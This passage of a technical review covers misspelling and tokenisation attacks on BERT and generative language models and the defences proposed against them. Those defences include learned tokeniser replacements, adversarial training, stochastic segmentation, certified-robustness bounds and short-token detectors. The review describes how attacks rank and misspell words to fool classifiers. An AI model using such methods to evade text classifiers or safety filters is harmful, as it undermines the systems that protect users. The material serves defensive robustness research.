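### A learned replacement for the tokeniser

In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) tried to keep more of the clean accuracy. They left BERT's encoder unchanged and replaced its tokeniser and vector table with a small network that takes characters as input. For each character, the network predicts whether a subword ends there and, if so, which vector to send to the encoder.

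They ran BERT's own tokeniser on correctly spelled sentences and recorded the subword boundaries and vectors. They then misspelled some of the sentences and trained the network to produce nearly the same output. A network trained this way should turn "natuee" into something close to the vector for "nature", whereas WordPiece would split it into three unrelated pieces. If a misspelling is ambiguous, the network can produce a vector between two candidate words, whereas a corrector has to choose one.

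Jezabek and Singh also built a lightweight attack to test their system. It ranks words by how much more often they occur in one class of training text than in the other, which requires no queries to the victim. It then tries up to four misspellings for each of ten words. One version edits only letters, and the other can also insert or remove spaces. The table gives accuracy on 500 texts from each dataset.

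| System | IMDb, clean | IMDb, letters | IMDb, letters and spaces | SST-2, clean | SST-2, letters | SST-2, letters and spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| BERT with MockingBERT | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

Robust encodings gave the best protection against letter edits, but they did worse than no defence once the attacker could also edit spaces. MockingBERT protected less against letter edits on SST-2, but space edits barely reduced its accuracy because its training had included them. When Jezabek and Singh left space edits out of the training, its accuracy on IMDb reviews with altered spaces fell from 69.0% to 60.2%.

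MockingBERT's protection came from training on misspellings; taking characters as input was not enough in itself. A version trained only on correct spelling scored 56.4% on IMDb under letter edits, below ordinary BERT.

These figures probably overstate the robustness of all three systems, because the attack was relatively weak. It left BERT with 42.2% accuracy on SST-2, whereas the search by Jones and colleagues left it with 8.7%. MockingBERT offers no guarantee against a more thorough search. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to robust encodings, which scored 83.1% on clean SST-2 text in the original paper but 75.8% here.

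### Training on misspelled text

Developers can also train the classifier itself on misspellings instead of using an extra component. They can add randomly misspelled copies of the training texts (data augmentation), or search for misspellings that fool the current model and train on those (adversarial training).

Neither adversarial training nor training with random misspellings has worked well for BERT. Pruthi and colleagues found that one adversarial swap of letters lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and that adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%. With their spelling corrector, it reached 88.3%. Jones and colleagues found that training with random misspellings raised accuracy under attack from 8.7% to 17.1% on SST-2 but lowered it from 10.0% to 1.0% on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset. In Jezabek and Singh's test on IMDb, BERT trained with random misspellings had 53.6%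 accuracy under attack, compared with 60.6% for ordinary BERT, although its accuracy on unaltered text was slightly higher.

The number of possible misspellings helps to explain these results. A single edit can turn a long word into any of several hundred misspellings, and WordPiece may split each one differently. Jones and colleagues added four misspelled copies of each training text, which cover very few of these possibilities. MockingBERT's network was trained to map many misspellings of a word to the same vector. Training a classifier only on labels provides no such direct training signal about individual words.

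Subwords also make adversarial training harder. In image recognition, its most successful form uses gradients to find the worst small change to each training image. Jones and colleagues point out that this method doesn't transfer to BERT, because different misspellings of a word produce different numbers of tokens. Training on examples from one attack may also leave a model vulnerable to others, as happened with RoBERTa in the CheckThat! shared task.

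### Training on varied segmentations

Another approach varies the tokens during training but keeps the spelling correct. It goes back to BPE-dropout (Provilkov et al., 2020), which randomly skips some merges each time the model trains on a text. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, BPE normally splits "hugs" into `hu` and `##gs`. If it skips the merge of "g" and "s", the result is `hug` and `##s`, and if it skips every merge, the model receives four single letters. The model learns that several token sequences can represent the same word.

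In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger and colleagues tested this idea on generative models and compared several ways to choose the segmentations:

- **StochasTok**, an existing method, picks a token at random, splits it into two vocabulary entries, and repeats. It can't reach every segmentation. It can't split "revolution" into `re`, `vol` and `ution` if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it would have to pass through one of them.
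- **StochasTok-Uni** first decides how many times to split each token, then gives every segmentation with that many pieces an equal chance.
- **Uniform-K** fixes the number of splits for the whole text and gives all matching segmentations an equal chance, including those in which a piece crosses an old token boundary.

A Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned in the ordinary way on questions about spelling, such as which letters a word contains, answered 94.0% correctly under the canonical tokenisation. Its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when each question was segmented at random. With slightly varied segmentation during training, the fall was 11.7 points for StochasTok, 8.8 for StochasTok-Uni and 4.8 for Uniform-K. With more variation, all three methods almost eliminated the fall. Accuracy under the canonical tokenisation stayed between 93.6% and 96.2%, and running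 the model took no extra computation.

The difference was larger when an attacker searched for the most harmful segmentation. The ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while the model trained with Uniform-K kept 69.6%. Steger and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far the output of a simplified one-layer model can move. The limit grows with the square root of the token edit distance, so quadrupling the distance only doubles the limit.

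The loss of 29.8 points may not be typical of other tasks, because spelling questions depend unusually heavily on how the tokeniser groups letters. In a separate test, a larger Llama model with no fine-tuning lost 13.6 points on the spelling questions but only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six general benchmarks.

A model that is robust to other segmentations of the same text can still fail on typing errors. These tests changed only the segmentation, whereas a typing error changes both the letters and the tokens. A model may learn that `nat` and `ure` together mean "nature" and still misinterpret a misspelling split into `nat`, `##ue` and `##e`.

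Training on varied segmentations might still help indirectly by teaching the model more about short pieces. Jezabek and Singh mention that Provilkov and colleagues saw some resilience to misspellings as a side effect of BPE-dropout. *MaxMatch-Dropout* adapts the technique to WordPiece, so a researcher could test this by training BERT with and without MaxMatch-Dropout and running the same misspelling attack on both versions.

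### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

The exact figures for robust encodings depend on the assumption that an attacker edits each word once and does not change its first or last character. Other researchers have sought guarantees that cover any edits within a given character edit distance.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed such a method, LipsLev, for convolutional networks that take single characters as input. (Abad Rocamora also led the work on Charmer.) The method computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much one character edit can change the margin between the correct label's score and another label's score. The guaranteed number of edits is then

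certified radius = margin ÷ G, rounded down

with the smallest result over all the wrong labels. If the correct label scores 3.4, the runner-up scores 1.1 and G is 1, the margin is 2.3 and the radius is 2. Two edits can lower the margin to 0.3 at worst, so the label can't change.

LipsLev calculates G by multiplying together a limit for each part of the network. At the input, replacing a character changes its vector by at most the greatest distance between any two character vectors, and inserting or deleting one changes the input by at most the length of the longest vector. Each later layer can enlarge the change only by a factor that depends on its weights. Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept G at 1 during training, because a large G would make the guarantee useless. Checking a text takes a single run of the network, whereas an earlier method had to run part of the network for every possible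 edit, potentially tens of thousands of times.

On AG-News, LipsLev guaranteed the correct label for 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. The remaining texts may also be safe, since the method can fail to prove that a safe text is safe. Both distances are well below the average of 3.7 edits that Charmer needed to fool BERT on the same dataset. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2019) guaranteed 74.9% accuracy on SST-2 for up to three replaced characters, according to Jones and colleagues, but it did not cover insertions or deletions.

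LipsLev doesn't apply to BERT because its calculation needs each character to have its own vector, and in BERT one wrong letter can replace a token with several unrelated ones. Jones and colleagues say that the limits computed by earlier methods become too loose to be useful in a network as deep as BERT.

*CERT-ED* (2024) describes a guarantee based on random deletion, which treats the classifier as a closed box. The defender deletes random parts of the text many times, classifies what is left, and averages the results. Suppose that each unit of text has probability p of deletion and that an attacker has replaced r units. With probability pʳ, the deletion removes all the replaced units, and the original and the altered text then leave the same remainder. The average score of a label can therefore differ between the two texts by at most

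1 − pʳ

With p = 0.9 and r = 2, this is 0.19. The winning label could lose 0.19 and the runner-up could gain as much, so a lead of more than 0.38 guarantees the label. However, the classifier receives only a tenth of each text, or about one word of a nine-word sentence. A lower p leaves more text but weakens the guarantee. At p = 0.5, guaranteeing the label against even one replacement would require a lead greater than 1, which is impossible.

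If the method deletes subword tokens, the misspelling "inspird" counts as several edits, so a guarantee for two token edits might not cover a single typing error. Guarantees of this type also hold only with high probability, because the defender has to estimate the averages from a sample.

All such guarantees assume that the correct label stays the same within the permitted distance. But a single edit can change "not good" to "now good", which changes the correct label. A classifier certified for that sentence at distance one must give both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A larger certified radius therefore isn't always an improvement, especially for short texts where one word decides the label.

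### Looking for unusually short tokens

A defender can also try to detect altered text without correcting it. Misspellings tend to break words into short pieces, so a low average number of characters per token may be a warning sign. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a detector based on this idea. The detector takes little compute because it needs only the tokeniser.

A single misspelling barely changes a text's average number of letters per token. The sentence "The two contenders are ready for the final match" has 40 letters in ten tokens, an average of 4.0. Misspelling "contenders" as "contelders" raises the count to eleven tokens and lowers the average only to 3.6. In a long review, the change would be hard to notice. The method should work better on heavily altered text.

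Checking each word separately would make the detector more sensitive but would also cause false alarms. The misspelling "contelders" has 3.3 letters per token, while the correctly spelled "tomfoolery" and the surname Bratt (`brat`, `##t`) each have 2.5, so a threshold that catches the misspelling would flag them too. It would still miss "abd" for "and", because each is a single token of three letters.

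Names, dialect and informal spellings are likely to cause many false alarms, since most are too rare to have tokens of their own. Other languages are affected too. In TokSuite's measurements, GPT-2's tokeniser averaged 1.30 tokens per word for English, 1.99 for Italian and 3.20 for Turkish, so a threshold set on standard English could flag much ordinary Turkish text as suspicious. The multilingual mBERT tokeniser narrows the gap, averaging 1.15 tokens per word for English and 1.99 for Turkish.

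Rejecting flagged texts would therefore put some groups of writers at a disadvantage. It would be safer to use the detector to decide which texts go to a spelling corrector or a human reviewer. Before doing even that, a developer should measure the false alarm rate separately for names, dialects and each language the classifier is likely to receive.
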